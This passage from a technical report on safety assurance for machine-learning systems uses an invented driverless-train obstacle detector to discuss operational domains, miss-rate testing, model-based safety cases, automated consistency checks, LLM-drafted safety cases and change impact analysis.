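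Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues do much the same with "partial operational domains". They start with one set of conditions, such as sunny weather, and add others, such as rain, until the sets cover everything in the ODD that affects the ML component. They also record the conditions they leave out, which for a lane detector might include the air temperature but not the state of the road surface. A reviewer can then check the sets against the full ODD for gaps.

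*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) goes further by giving every layer of an aircraft system's design its own ODD, including the ML part. However, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the boundaries of a system's ODD don't always match the boundaries in the data that matter to an ML component. For the train, "daylight, clear" includes low sun reflecting off wet rails, which may look nothing like the training images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the architecture to ensure that the component receives only inputs that are both within its ODD and consistent with the data used to develop it.

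### One requirement for the train

Goal G1 requires the train to brake for people and heavy obstacles within its ODD, with a PFD of at most 1%. In the earlier figures, the detector misses 4% of obstacles and the checker misses 20% of those, so together they miss 0.8%. The figures below, also invented, show one way those totals could arise from three micro-ODDs.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Share of those that the checker also misses | Both miss |
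|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, clear | 70% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Night, clear | 20% | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Fog or heavy snow | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Whole ODD | 100% | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |

The train meets its target on average but misses one obstacle in 20 in fog or heavy snow. G1 doesn't specify whether the 1% is an average or applies in all conditions. Suppose the team decides that it applies in each micro-ODD, since a person on the track in fog gains nothing from the train's good record in sunshine. The detector's maximum miss rate is then 1% divided by the share of its misses that the checker also misses:

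Daylight or night: 1% / 10% = 10%

Fog or heavy snow: 1% / 50% = 2%

The detector has to be five times better in fog because the checker helps less there. It misses 10%, so it does not meet this requirement. The operator could exclude fog and heavy snow from the ODD, or the train could run more slowly in these conditions if tests showed that this helped enough. Either way, something has to recognise the conditions, and the safety case needs a claim that it does.

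At night, the limit on misses is 10%. To test this, the team first has to define a miss. The contract requires a signal within 0.5 seconds, so a correct signal after two seconds counts as a miss. The team also has to decide which postures to include, and this time it includes people lying down.

The team then runs 2,000 independent, representative night-time encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%, the detector may miss no more than 177 of them, or 8.85%. The pass mark is stricter than the limit because a detector with a true miss rate above 10% could miss fewer in the test by chance. A detector with a true miss rate of 8% would pass about nine times out of ten.

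This result still depends on the figure for the checker. If the checker missed 15% rather than 10% of the detector's misses at night, the detector's limit would fall to 6.7%, and the present detector would not meet it. Testing both channels together would again avoid this dependence, but the team would need at least 299 encounters without a joint miss in each micro-ODD, or at least 59,800 encounters across 200 micro-ODDs.

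### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

A measured miss rate also depends on the quality of the data. If annotators failed to label people lying down, the test wouldn't count a failure to detect them as a miss. The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, by Schnitzer and colleagues, addresses such weaknesses. A team lists the AI-specific concerns that apply to its system and breaks each one into sub-goals. For each sub-goal, it writes *verifiable requirements*, which must have a yes-or-no answer, and chooses metrics or other measures to provide the evidence.

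Schnitzer and colleagues apply this to the safe.trAIn track detector. Here are three of their requirements:

| Concern | Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Metric or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | Check the accuracy of the labels and their effect on performance | A human inspector reviews more than x% of the labels | Manual inspection of a sample |
| Problems with synthetic data | The detector performs about equally well on real and synthetic images | The difference in performance is within a set limit | Average overlap score on both sets of images |
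| Lack of robustness | The detector copes with the adverse conditions in the ODD | Its performance in each condition reaches a set minimum | Tests on images altered to imitate the condition |

The overlap score is *intersection over union* (IoU). It divides the area that the detector's output shares with the correct label by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1.

Some requirements have no metric. For example, a team might require a certain number of independent experts to approve the choice of model. Schnitzer and colleagues also exclude deliberate attacks on the detector because, according to the project's risk analysis, such attacks are very unlikely. A group of experts has to approve that argument.

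The Landscape leaves x and the other thresholds open. It warns that a fixed threshold could create false confidence, because a metric describes one component and its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. It calls for AI, safety and railway experts to assess the evidence together and record their reasons. It also acknowledges that dealing with every concern wouldn't produce an estimate of the probability of harm. A team would therefore need something like ISCaP to work out how good the detector has to be, and the Landscape to help show that the detector's test results are believable.

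### What safe.trAIn could and couldn't show

Zeller and Schnitzer judged that existing methods could deal with 17 of the project's 22 concerns, including inaccurate labels, overfitting and lack of robustness. The project could generate some evidence automatically, but other evidence came from reviews, documentation or trials. One data-quality method produces three-dimensional histograms that experts have to interpret. The project set thresholds where it could, and experts judged whether the evidence met them. Zeller and Schnitzer don't give the threshold values, so an outsider can't check how strict the thresholds were.

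The project did not demonstrate mitigation of four concerns:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | Proof that differences between synthetic and real images don't matter. The project had only a theoretical argument, and Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had shown it |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Methods for finding the rare, difficult cases in the ODD, and reliable detection of situations absent from the training data |
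| Uncertainty | Evidence that the team had sufficiently reduced the various kinds of uncertainty, and reliable monitoring in operation. The project did not address this topic |
| Data drift | A runtime monitor that notices when operating conditions or performance change significantly. Methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train |

Synthetic data and corner cases look like open research problems, while the project didn't try to solve the other two. Three of the four need some form of monitoring in operation. The example train relies on its runtime monitor to recognise unfamiliar images, so its designers can't just cite the project as evidence that such a monitor works.

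Zeller and Schnitzer consider the remaining concern, concept drift, irrelevant because the obstacles won't change much. They point out that humans won't evolve during the lifetime of a regional train. But a train may run for decades, and new kinds of vehicle may appear at level crossings in that time.

### Does average accuracy say anything about safety?

Even a well-measured average may be weak evidence of safety. AMLAS gives the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph speed limit. Reading it as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70, but an accuracy score counts both errors equally. The lane-keeping requirements have a similar problem. The requirement for the perception system limits how long a large position error may last, whereas the requirement for the model limits the mean squared error, which can be low even if a few errors are large.

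A detector with a better score can be less safe, as *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows for intersection over union (IoU). A box that cuts off a fifth of a person but otherwise fits exactly has an IoU of 0.8, yet a vehicle that stays out of the box could still hit the person. A box that covers the whole person but is twice as wide has an IoU of only 0.5, although a vehicle that stays out of it can't hit them.

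Cheng and colleagues therefore define a detection as safe only if the box contains the whole labelled pedestrian. They measure how far the boxes fall short of this in the training data and enlarge every box in operation accordingly. In their example, boxes become 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. Enlarging the boxes doesn't help if the detector misses someone completely, and it might also make the train stop needlessly for people on a platform.

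They then translated their safety argument into formal logic. The argument rested on two claims: that the enlarged boxes covered every label in the training data, and that the detector would behave the same way throughout the ODD. A theorem prover showed that both claims could be true and the conclusion still false, because the argument didn't include a claim that the labels covered the actual pedestrians.

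Another way to answer the objection is to use the ISCaP metrics, which count only errors that contribute to a specific hazard, in the conditions where it occurs. For example, if the hazard is hitting a stopped car ahead, failing to detect that car counts, but failing to detect a car parked beside the road doesn't. This largely answers the objection for known hazards, provided the team also knows how errors cluster. Burton suggests limiting clustering too, for example by setting a maximum number of errors in a row.

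Even with better metrics, the team has to estimate how often each situation will occur. Burton calls any measured failure rate an approximation, because nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations in a complex environment. Suppose the operator moves the train to a valley where fog or heavy snow accounts for 20% of encounters instead of 10%, and clear daylight for 60%. The same detector and checker would together miss 1.28% of obstacles, so the train would fail to meet the 1% target even on average.

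## Linking the argument to design models and checking consistency by tool

If the operator moves the train to a foggier valley, somebody has to find every claim that relied on the old weather data. When the safety case consists of documents and diagrams, that person has to read them all. Software can do part of this work, but only if it can read both the argument and the design.

An ordinary GSN drawing doesn't link the safety case to the architecture. Solution Sn1, for example, is a circle containing the words "recall test report for detector version 4", and nothing connects the word "detector" to a particular component. Engineers therefore store the safety case as a *model*, in which every goal and solution is a data record that can link to a component's record. A *metamodel* defines which kinds of records and links the model may contain.

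The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard from the Object Management Group, the consortium behind the design language SysML. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers first used GSN and CAE for physical documents, which refer to other material by name. SACM adds records for that material. A SACM safety case can contain arguments, definitions of terms, and artefacts such as test reports or design files. An artefact's record can hold the file's location and a rule for software to run on it. Somebody has to write the rule, which for Sn1 might be that the miss rate in the results file is at most 4%.

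### Weaving an argument from a design

Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, in *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, use such links to generate the argument itself. Their method needs three inputs:

- An *argument pattern* is a GSN argument with blanks, such as "{trusted software component} enforces its local policy".
- A *design model* describes the system's components and connections. Theirs is in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language).
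- A *weaving model* records which type of design element belongs in each blank.

A program goes through the pattern and looks up each blank in the weaving model. It then finds the design elements of the right type and copies in their names. If the pattern requires one goal per component, the program creates a copy of the goal and everything below it for each component.

Their example is a device that encrypts messages before they leave a protected network. A component called "crypto" encrypts the contents, while "bypass" lets through only valid headers, which must stay readable for the network to deliver the message. The device's security depends on these two components, so each gets a goal. The components that handle traffic on either side need no assurance.

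The links connect types of element rather than individual components, so they still work after many design changes. If the designers add a third trusted component, the program creates a goal for it the next time it runs. For the train, a pattern with one goal per protection would have produced the goal for the runtime monitor that the hand-drawn fragment left out.

Hawkins and colleagues see this as a remedy for "cartoon arguments", which follow a familiar pattern but contain little detail about the actual system. If the design model lacks some information, the matching part of the argument stays visibly blank. But people still have to write the pattern, and the program will reproduce any mistakes in it. A pattern with a goal for each channel but none for their combined misses would leave fog out of every argument the program generates.

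Wei and colleagues also object that weaving copies information into the argument but provides no way to check the files it came from. The paper on weaving shows that the method is feasible but doesn't test it at industrial scale.

### Claims inside the architecture model

Engineers can also write the claims into the architecture model. Wei and colleagues describe Resolute, a language for AADL models. A claim in Resolute is a logical rule that queries the design. For example, a claim about a process's total delay can depend on the sum of its parts' delays.

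A similar rule for the train would add up the components' reaction times and compare the total with the 1-second limit. If somebody entered detector version 5's longer reaction time, the claim would fail, and nobody would have to remember that the detector affects the total. Wei and colleagues doubt that Resolute is enough for safety arguments in general, because such arguments also need hazard data, which an architecture model may not contain.

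The argument could still describe a model that differs from the finished product. *Architecture-Driven Assurance for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2018) describes tools at the aerospace company Rockwell Collins that generate both the assurance case and implementation code from the same AADL model. A formally verified operating-system kernel then allows information to flow between components only where the architecture defines it. This approach would suit the train's brake controller, but it would help less with the detector, whose behaviour is learned, and not at all if a technician fitted the wrong camera.

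### Arguments from hazard and failure analysis

In *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024) generate a GSN argument from an STPA hazard analysis stored in SysML. The analysis has six stages, which identify in turn losses, hazards, the commands that components give each other, the ways each command could be unsafe, the scenarios that could lead to unsafe commands, and the measures against those scenarios. The argument has a level of goals for each stage, so a program can build it branch by branch.

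The example system warns pilots of possible collisions. Giving no warning when two aircraft are on a collision course would be unsafe. In one scenario, this happens because the pilot has selected the wrong operating mode. One measure against this is to show the pilot the current mode. The program creates a goal for this measure and links the goal to the scenario. If the same measure addresses several scenarios, they share the goal.

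The framework also adds assumptions at each level, such as that the analysts have found all the unsafe commands. Each assumption needs a justification, such as a peer review. The software warns if there is no justification or if nobody has carried it out yet, but it can't assess the quality of the review. If the train's analysts never thought of a person lying across the rails, there would be no scenario, goal or specific warning for that case. Ahlbrecht and colleagues caution that generating a safety case doesn't guarantee that the argument is correct or sufficient, and that automation may create false confidence.

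Researchers at the University of Hull have developed a method in which the engineer first records how each component can fail (Retouniotis, Papadopoulos and Sorokos, 2025, in *Andromeda*). Software then builds fault trees, finds the smallest combinations of failures that cause each hazard, and gives each component a *development assurance level*. In aviation, these levels run from A, the most demanding, to E.

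Suppose a level A hazard occurs only if two components both fail. The rules allow one component to be level A and the other level C, or both to be level B. The case study assigns costs of 100 to level A, 80 to B and 40 to C, so A and C together cost 140, while two Bs cost 160. The software searches for the cheapest permitted combination across the whole system, then uses a pattern to generate the argument that the levels are appropriate.

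The case study is an aircraft brake system based on the Boeing 787. The tool took a few seconds to generate thousands of argument nodes from a model with 152 elements, which Retouniotis and colleagues estimate would take several days by hand. If a supplier changes, the engineer can update the failure data and regenerate the argument instead of finding every outdated sentence. However, someone still has to review the thousands of nodes, and the evidence from outside users consists of informal interviews.

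The approach also needs a description of how each component fails. For the train's detector, the fault tree would end at "misses an obstacle", as it would in a Digital Dependability Identity.

### Checkable safety cases

A team that already has a safety case may prefer to check it rather than generate a new one. *Checkable Safety Cases*, by Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, replaces some free-text goals with standard types that link to specific records. A "Requirement Satisfaction" goal, for example, links to one requirement, so software can identify what the goal is about and check it when that requirement changes.

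They apply this to a system that drives a car through intersections:

| Change to the design records | Warning |
|---|---|
| An engineer deletes the requirement to detect potholes and small objects | A goal links to a requirement that no longer exists |
| An engineer adds a requirement for short-range cameras | No goal argues that the system satisfies it |
| An engineer adds a requirement that derives from a different safety goal | The requirement can't support the goal above it |
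| An engineer adds a requirement with an unsuitable integrity level | The requirements together don't justify the level of the goal above them |
| An engineer changes "medium range" to "long range" in a requirement | The verification result is out of date |

The engineers deleted the pothole requirement because detecting objects that small hindered the system's performance. They could clear the tool's warning by also deleting the goal from the safety argument. The argument and the requirements would then agree, but the car would no longer be required to detect potholes. A check that every hazard has a goal would reveal this only if potholes were on the list of hazards.

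Cârlan and colleagues have automated these five kinds of check, but not the comparison between a safety case and its ODD. They also assume that models exist for all the relevant documents, but many projects have plain text instead, sometimes in tools that other software can't access. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance* describes a tool called ExplicitCase, which can also mark other goals that a change might affect, but leaves the decision to an engineer.

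### ACCESS and the underwater vehicle

ACCESS is a seven-step method for developing a system around its assurance case, from planning to operation. Wei and colleagues demonstrate it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. A safety controller sits between the operator and the autopilot. One of its goals is to switch to a cautious mode and slow the vehicle to 0.1 metres per second when it senses a stationary obstacle nearby.

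Their tool, ACME, follows links from the argument to other files and runs checks on them:

| Linked material | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet of electronic failures | Protections and design keep the hardware above a 90% fault metric |
| Model of the controller's operating modes | The model contains the required switches to the cautious mode |
| Mathematical proof | The theorem prover Isabelle accepts the proof that the controller can't get stuck |
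| The safety case, translated into formal notation | The argument is well formed, and unsupported claims are marked |
| Simulated sensor readings | The readings stay within set ranges, with a check every 50 milliseconds |

The 90% check shows how this works. The metric is one minus the rate of dangerous failures that no protection catches, divided by the total failure rate of the safety-related parts. For the example parts in the sensor's power supply, the total is 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 are dangerous and uncaught:

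1 − 8.5 / 129 = 93.4%

Most of the total comes from a microcontroller whose memory has error correction. Without error correction, the dangerous rate would rise to 107.5 and the metric would fall to 16.7%, so ACME would report a problem. But ACME reads the spreadsheet, not the circuit board, so if somebody removed the error correction without updating the spreadsheet, the result would still be 93.4%.

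The rules can also contain mistakes. One rule uses three mode changes called t4, t6 and t7, while its explanation lists t4, t5 and t6. This may only be a misprint, but a rule that named the wrong mode change would check the wrong part of the design.

Wei and colleagues compared the time that three engineers needed to develop a power supply and its assurance case. Over the first five steps, which all three completed, the engineer working with text documents took 505 minutes, the one using models without ACME took 185, and the one using ACME took 83. With only one engineer per method, it is impossible to separate the effect of the tool from that of the person. The ACME user spent just four minutes on steps four and five, which include verification and evaluation. That might be enough time to run the rules, but hardly enough to write them.

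Model size was less of a problem. ACME evaluated 5,689 model elements in 4.1 seconds and ran out of memory only on an artificially enlarged set of several hundred million.

The main gap is between the model and the vehicle, because the case study doesn't support the safety case's claim that the controller's software has been validated against the model of its operating modes. The vehicle wasn't ready for operational trials, so even the sensor readings came from a simulation.

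### Three checks for the train

The train's team could start with something much simpler than ACME. Suppose each claim and assumption lists the components it refers to, each test report lists the versions tested, and the design model marks which components are protections. Three short checks then cover the working test of agreement from the start of the report:

```
CHECK 1: statements about missing components
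for each statement in claims and assumptions:
    for each component in statement.refers_to:
        if component is not in design:
            warn(statement, component)

CHECK 2: protections that no claim uses
for each component in design:
    if component.is_protection:
        if no claim refers to component:
            warn(component)

CHECK 3: evidence from outdated versions
for each report in evidence:
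    for each (component, version) in report.tested:
        if component is not in design
           or version differs from design.version(component):
            warn(report, component, version)
```

In the original GSN fragment, G2 refers to the detector, G3 to the lidar-based checker and G4 to the brake controller. Assumption A1, that the two channels miss obstacles independently, refers to the detector and the checker. The team now replaces the lidar-based checker with a radar-based one and retrains the detector.

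| Component | Version before | Version after | Protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 | 1 | No |
| ML obstacle detector | 4 | 5 | No |
| Lidar-based checker | 2 | Removed | Yes |
| Radar-based checker | Not present | 1 | Yes |
| Runtime monitor | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Brake controller | 3 | 3 | No |

Before the change, the checks produce one warning, because no claim refers to the runtime monitor. Afterwards, they produce six:

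| Check | Warnings after the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | G3 and A1 refer to the lidar-based checker, which the train no longer has |
| 2 | No claim refers to the radar-based checker or the runtime monitor |
| 3 | Sn1 is about detector version 4, and Sn2 is about the lidar-based checker |

The tool gives no warning about Sn3, the test report for the brake controller, because the controller is still version 3. But nobody has tested whether the controller responds correctly to the radar's signals. To catch this, the team would have to record which other components supplied signals in the test, and include their versions in Sn3.

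### What a pass establishes

The team can clear the six warnings by linking G3 and A1 to the radar, adding a goal for the monitor, and attaching new test reports. All three checks will then pass, which shows that the recorded references are complete and current by the team's own rules. Every link leads to a component in the design model, every marked protection has a claim, and every report lists current versions.

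Passing the checks doesn't establish that the claims are true. Even if the new radar report showed that the radar misses half of all people, Check 3 would pass because it reads only the version number. The team could add a rule about the miss rate, like the 90% rule for the underwater vehicle. But it would be hard to write a rule that checks whether the tests represent the ODD or whether anyone has thought of people lying down.

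Passing such a check also does not show that the reasoning is sound. If engineers translate the argument into formal logic, software can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Cheng and colleagues did this and found a missing claim about labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite John Rushby's distinction between doubts about logic, which such methods might remove, and doubts about the system and its environment, which still require expert judgement.

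The design model may also differ from the train. If the model lists detector version 5 but a technician has installed version 4 on one train, the checks will still pass for the whole fleet. The team could reduce this risk by having each train report a digital fingerprint of its installed detector file and comparing it with the fingerprint in the design model. This comparison would not reveal a camera that has come loose and points at the sky.

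### Safety cases drafted by language models

Many projects have only ordinary design documents, which language models can read without a special format. Odu, Boaye Belle and Wang tried this on an open-source self-driving system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025). They first used AMLAS patterns to write a safety case by hand for the component that predicts where other road users will go. It had 38 GSN elements, including 15 goals and 5 solutions. Two of the researchers rated the first draft on nine criteria, and the average was 1.28 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

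They then gave GPT-4o the patterns and one worked example, and judged its output against the handwritten case. They conclude that combining human expertise with a language model is a promising way to create safety cases semi-automatically.

Similarity to the handwritten case is a weak test of quality, though. That case requires the average error in a predicted position to be at most 0.001 metres. It's hard to see how any component could predict a pedestrian's future position to within a millimetre, and Odu and colleagues had no real-time driving data. A language model that copied this requirement would match the reference perfectly. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) criticises such replication checks, and also quizzes about notation whose answers are in online manuals.

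In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to consistency. Their language model searched a company's documents repeatedly and drafted 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. The cases covered cybersecurity requirements under EU law, not safety. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a document. The other 49 could help the company find gaps in its documentation, but a tool like Check 3 would have no source to examine for them.

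Ikhwantri and colleagues point out that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They also trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on an auditor's records, but the test had at most 30 pairs of statements, all about the same product. The product's owner gave the explanations for such judgements an average plausibility score of 3.06 out of 5.

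*LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review GSN arguments as well. Ikhwantri and colleagues report that such reviews are often vague because the models lack access to technical context. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that generated cases also raise problems of trust and bias.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the wildfire study used a fairly small one that could run locally and keep the company's documents private. Stronger models would probably write better drafts. A stronger model might even detect that the train's safety case describes a two-megapixel camera while the supplier's datasheet describes an eight-megapixel one. Someone would still have to inspect the train to find out which camera is installed.

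## Updating the argument when the design, the model or its surroundings change

When the train gets a new detector, a version check can show that the old test report is out of date, but not which other claims the new detector has made false. Engineers call the search for those claims *change impact analysis*. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, cite a study suggesting that engineers spend an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on it. They seem to find the affected source code more easily than the affected requirements, specifications and tests.

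### From a changed component to a list of claims

Kokaly and colleagues have developed a method for safety cases in GSN. It needs a model of the design before and after the change, and traceability links from the design to the safety case. With the repair added at the end, the procedure has six steps:

1. List the design elements that the engineers added, deleted or modified.
2. Follow the connections within the design to find other elements that the change might affect.
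3. Follow the traceability links from all these elements to the safety case.
4. Mark each claim, strategy, context entry and item of evidence. *Revise* means that its content may have to change, because it refers to something the engineers deleted or modified. *Recheck* means that the content can stay but may no longer be true or valid. *Reuse* means that the change doesn't affect it.
5. Spread the "recheck" marks. They go to everything directly connected to a "revise" element, then upwards from evidence to the goal it supports and from each sub-goal to the goal above.
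6. Repair the argument by rewriting claims, repeating tests and adding whatever is missing.

A program can carry out steps 2 to 5. In Kokaly and colleagues' example, a car has an electric sliding door that may move only when the car is travelling at 15 km/h or less. A control unit checks the speed, and a redundant switch cuts the power to the door above that speed. If the manufacturer removes the switch, the program marks four goals and four items of evidence "revise" because they refer to the switch. It marks four other elements "recheck". One goal stays "reuse" because it has no link to any component.

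Kokaly and colleagues describe the method as sound, meaning it doesn't miss any affected element. But this is true only if the links are complete. The method will treat a goal without links as reusable even if somebody forgot to link it.

### A better detector that breaks the system claim

Suppose the team retrains the detector and releases version 6, which misses only 3% of obstacles instead of the baseline 4%. Nobody has touched the checker, but it now misses 40% of the obstacles that the detector misses, up from 20%:

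Version 5: 4% × 20% = 0.8%

Version 6: 3% × 40% = 1.2%

The detector has improved, and the train no longer meets its 1% target. These invented figures show how that could happen:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Version 5 misses | Version 6 misses | Share of those that the checker also misses | Both miss, version 5 | Both miss, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, clear | 70% | 2% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
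| Night, clear | 20% | 8% | 2% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Fog or heavy snow | 10% | 10% | 22.5% | 50% | 5% | 11.25% |
| Whole ODD | 100% | 4% | 3% | 20%, then 40% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The new training images came mostly from clear weather. The detector improved in clear weather, where the checker already found nine out of ten of its misses, but got worse in fog and snow, where the checker found only half.

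Suppose the safety case now contains the goals below. The second column shows the marks the basic method would produce if all the links were in place.

| Goal | Mark | What the engineers find |
|---|---|---|
| G1: The train misses at most 1% of obstacles | Recheck | False, it misses 1.2% |
| G2: The detector misses at most 4% | Revise | True, and the wording can stay |
| G3: The checker misses at most 10% | Reuse | Still true |
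| G4: The brake controller stops the train whenever a signal arrives | Recheck | Still true, because the signals haven't changed |
| G5: The checker misses at most 25% of the obstacles that the detector misses | Revise | False, it misses 40% |
| G6: The monitor signals images unlike the detector's training data | Recheck | False until someone updates the monitor |

The important link is the one from G5 to the detector, which would be easy to leave out because G5 looks like a claim about the checker. Without that link, G5 would keep its "reuse" mark. G1 would still get a "recheck" mark because of G2, but an engineer who rechecked G1 would multiply the new 3% by the old 20%, get 0.6%, and conclude that the train had become safer.

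The team could also base the claim on the obstacles that the checker misses. The checker is unchanged, so it still misses the same 10% of obstacles, or 1,000 in every 10,000 encounters. To meet the 1% target, the detector can miss at most 100 of those 1,000. Version 5 missed 80, and version 6 misses 120. If the team kept a set of recorded encounters in which the checker had missed the obstacle, it could test every new detector on them before release. The developers would have to keep these encounters out of the training data and collect new ones whenever the checker changed. But the test would be part of the detector's acceptance procedure, where the people who retrain the detector would see the result.

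### Six ways to flag less

G2 and G4 both survived the change, so marking them created work without finding a problem. The basic method marks everything that might depend on a change, and in a real design most components connect to each other somehow. Kokaly and colleagues suggest six techniques for producing fewer unnecessary marks:

| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Link the individual names in a claim, not just the whole claim | If only the redundant switch changes, engineers can leave the part of a claim about the speed sensor alone |
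| Record which kinds of change matter to each link | A new door state, "stuck", doesn't affect a claim about a door that is open, but it does affect one about a door that is "not closed" |
| Use the logic of the strategy | If either of two sub-goals is enough to support a goal, the goal stays true while one of them is unaffected |
| Separate rewording from rechecking | Renaming the switch changes the text of a claim but not whether it is true |
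| Ignore evidence that has become stronger | A claim of 90% accuracy still holds if new tests show 100% |
| Treat integrity levels separately | Without the redundant switch, the control unit has to meet a stricter level, so its tests need strengthening although the claim itself stays the same |

Most of these techniques need information from an expert, such as a table of the changes that matter to each link, and a mistake in that information can hide a real problem. With the fifth technique, the train's team would correctly skip rechecking G2, because a 3% miss rate is stronger evidence than 4%. But if the expert applied the same reasoning to G5, the team would miss the fault, because G5 depends on which obstacles the detector misses as well as how many.

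To measure the benefit, Kokaly and colleagues assume that a revision takes two units of effort and a recheck takes one. For the sliding door, the first technique alone reduces the effort from 48 units to 28. The whole saving comes from revising fewer names in the four goals about the switch. But one of these goals states that the switch receives accurate speed data. An engineer would probably delete that goal once the switch was gone, rather than revise the names in it, so the real saving could be much smaller.

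The method also doesn't show which new claims an added component needs. If the designers gave the train a second camera, the program would find existing claims that the camera might affect, but it wouldn't propose a claim that the two cameras agree.

### Formulas, version lists and contracts

After a change, a program can re-evaluate all the claims instead of predicting which ones are affected. Björnander and colleagues attach a formula, such as the sum of the reaction times in the airbag example, to each suitable goal, and their tool checks it against the properties in the current AADL model. This suits anything engineers can measure. The researchers think compliance with a standard can also be formalised, but that staff competence can be formalised only partly and a good service record is harder to formalise. When they published the method, the tool couldn't detect arguments about components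 that engineers had recently removed.

A formula for G1 would have revealed the faulty detector only if somebody had updated the overlap between the two channels. The overlap is a property of the pair, so it has no obvious place in the description of either component. The tool would keep using 20% until somebody repeated the joint test.

Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose a version check much like the one already described for the train. They also suggest recording what each input to the evidence was produced from. G5 needs this record because the direct inputs to its test report are the checker and a list of obstacles, and the list came from running version 5 of the detector. A program could discover that dependence only by tracing the list back to its source. Jaradat and Graydon hadn't implemented these checks or studied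 their value.

*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) adds safety contracts that store the thresholds of selected requirements, and a way to identify the components most sensitive to a particular change. A simple version for the train would calculate how much each value could change before a claim became false. In the earlier reaction-time example, the camera takes 0.1 seconds, the detector 0.4 and the brake controller 0.4, with a limit of 1 second. The camera could take twice as long before the claim failed, but the detector could take only 25% longer. The team should therefore pay closer attention to the detector's speed when changing the network.

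Changing one value at a time can be misleading, though. If the checker misses 20% of the obstacles that the detector misses, the detector's miss rate could rise to 5% before G1 failed, so a fall to 3% looks safe. Version 6 also satisfies the detector's contract, which guarantees that it signals at least 96% of obstacles. But retraining also changed the share of the detector's misses that the checker misses, which the contract does not cover.

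### Five kinds of change to an ML system

What the team has to redo depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Example on the train | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developers retrain the same network on the same images with different settings | Every test that involved the detector, including joint tests with the checker |
| New data | They add images from a snowy winter | The same tests, plus claims about labels and coverage of the ODD, and the monitor's reference images |
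| New task | The detector has to outline each obstacle, not just signal it | The definition of an error, and with it the metrics, limits and probably the structure of the argument |
| New sensor | The operator fits a camera with a higher resolution | The detector's assumptions about its input, timing, the monitor, and probably the training data |
| New ODD | The train moves to a foggier valley | Every claim that relied on how often each condition occurs |

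New weights are easy to overlook in a comparison of the two designs, and a new ODD doesn't appear at all, because the train hasn't changed. The team can record the ODD as an element with its own version and links, so that a change in the weather data triggers the same procedure as a new component.

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes affecting a driverless factory vehicle by how much repair its safety case needs. In the simplest case, all the evidence remains valid and the engineers only update values in the safety case. In the next, some evidence has become invalid, but they can restore it, for example by collecting more data. In the hardest, the safety case's old structure no longer works, as when the system switches from detecting objects to labelling every pixel in an image, which leads to different kinds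 of error.

To find the affected evidence, they give each item descriptive tags and turn as much as possible into metrics or logical formulas. For example, they argue that a false alarm reduces the vehicle's performance but not its safety, which assumes that the vehicle behind keeps at least its maximum braking distance. If the factory introduced heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, a search for the tag "braking distance" would find this assumption, and a program could evaluate the formula with the new figure. Such tags would also help with the train's "Data collection" branch, whose text never mentions the detector.

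Some changes are harmless. If the vehicle processes more images per second, the formula for its stopping distance shows that it can only stop sooner. But Cheng and colleagues warn that the argument may have gaps, so repeating some tests may still be worthwhile. They built a research prototype but give no figures for how much time it saves.

### Regenerating the argument

A program that generated the argument can be run again after a change. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) do this to update the safety cases of a whole family of products at once. They use the same three labels as Kokaly and colleagues, but with stricter meanings. "Reuse" means the analysis has established that a claim still holds, "revise" means it has established that the claim doesn't, and "recheck" means it has established neither.

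The analysis first goes down through the argument, updating references to the design and rerunning the steps that created the sub-goals. It then goes back up to determine whether the evidence still supports the goals. It can't analyse a step that somebody wrote by hand, so it marks that step and everything below it "recheck".

They tried this on a family of 20 medical infusion pumps with different combinations of features. The top claim was that a pump stops delivering a drug immediately after an alarm. The researchers then added programmable infusions and changed the visual display. The analysis produced different results for different pumps:

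- Existing pumps without a display kept all their assurance.
- Existing pumps with a display needed some evidence rechecked.
- Pumps with the new feature needed a new goal, because the feature had introduced an alarm that the argument didn't cover.

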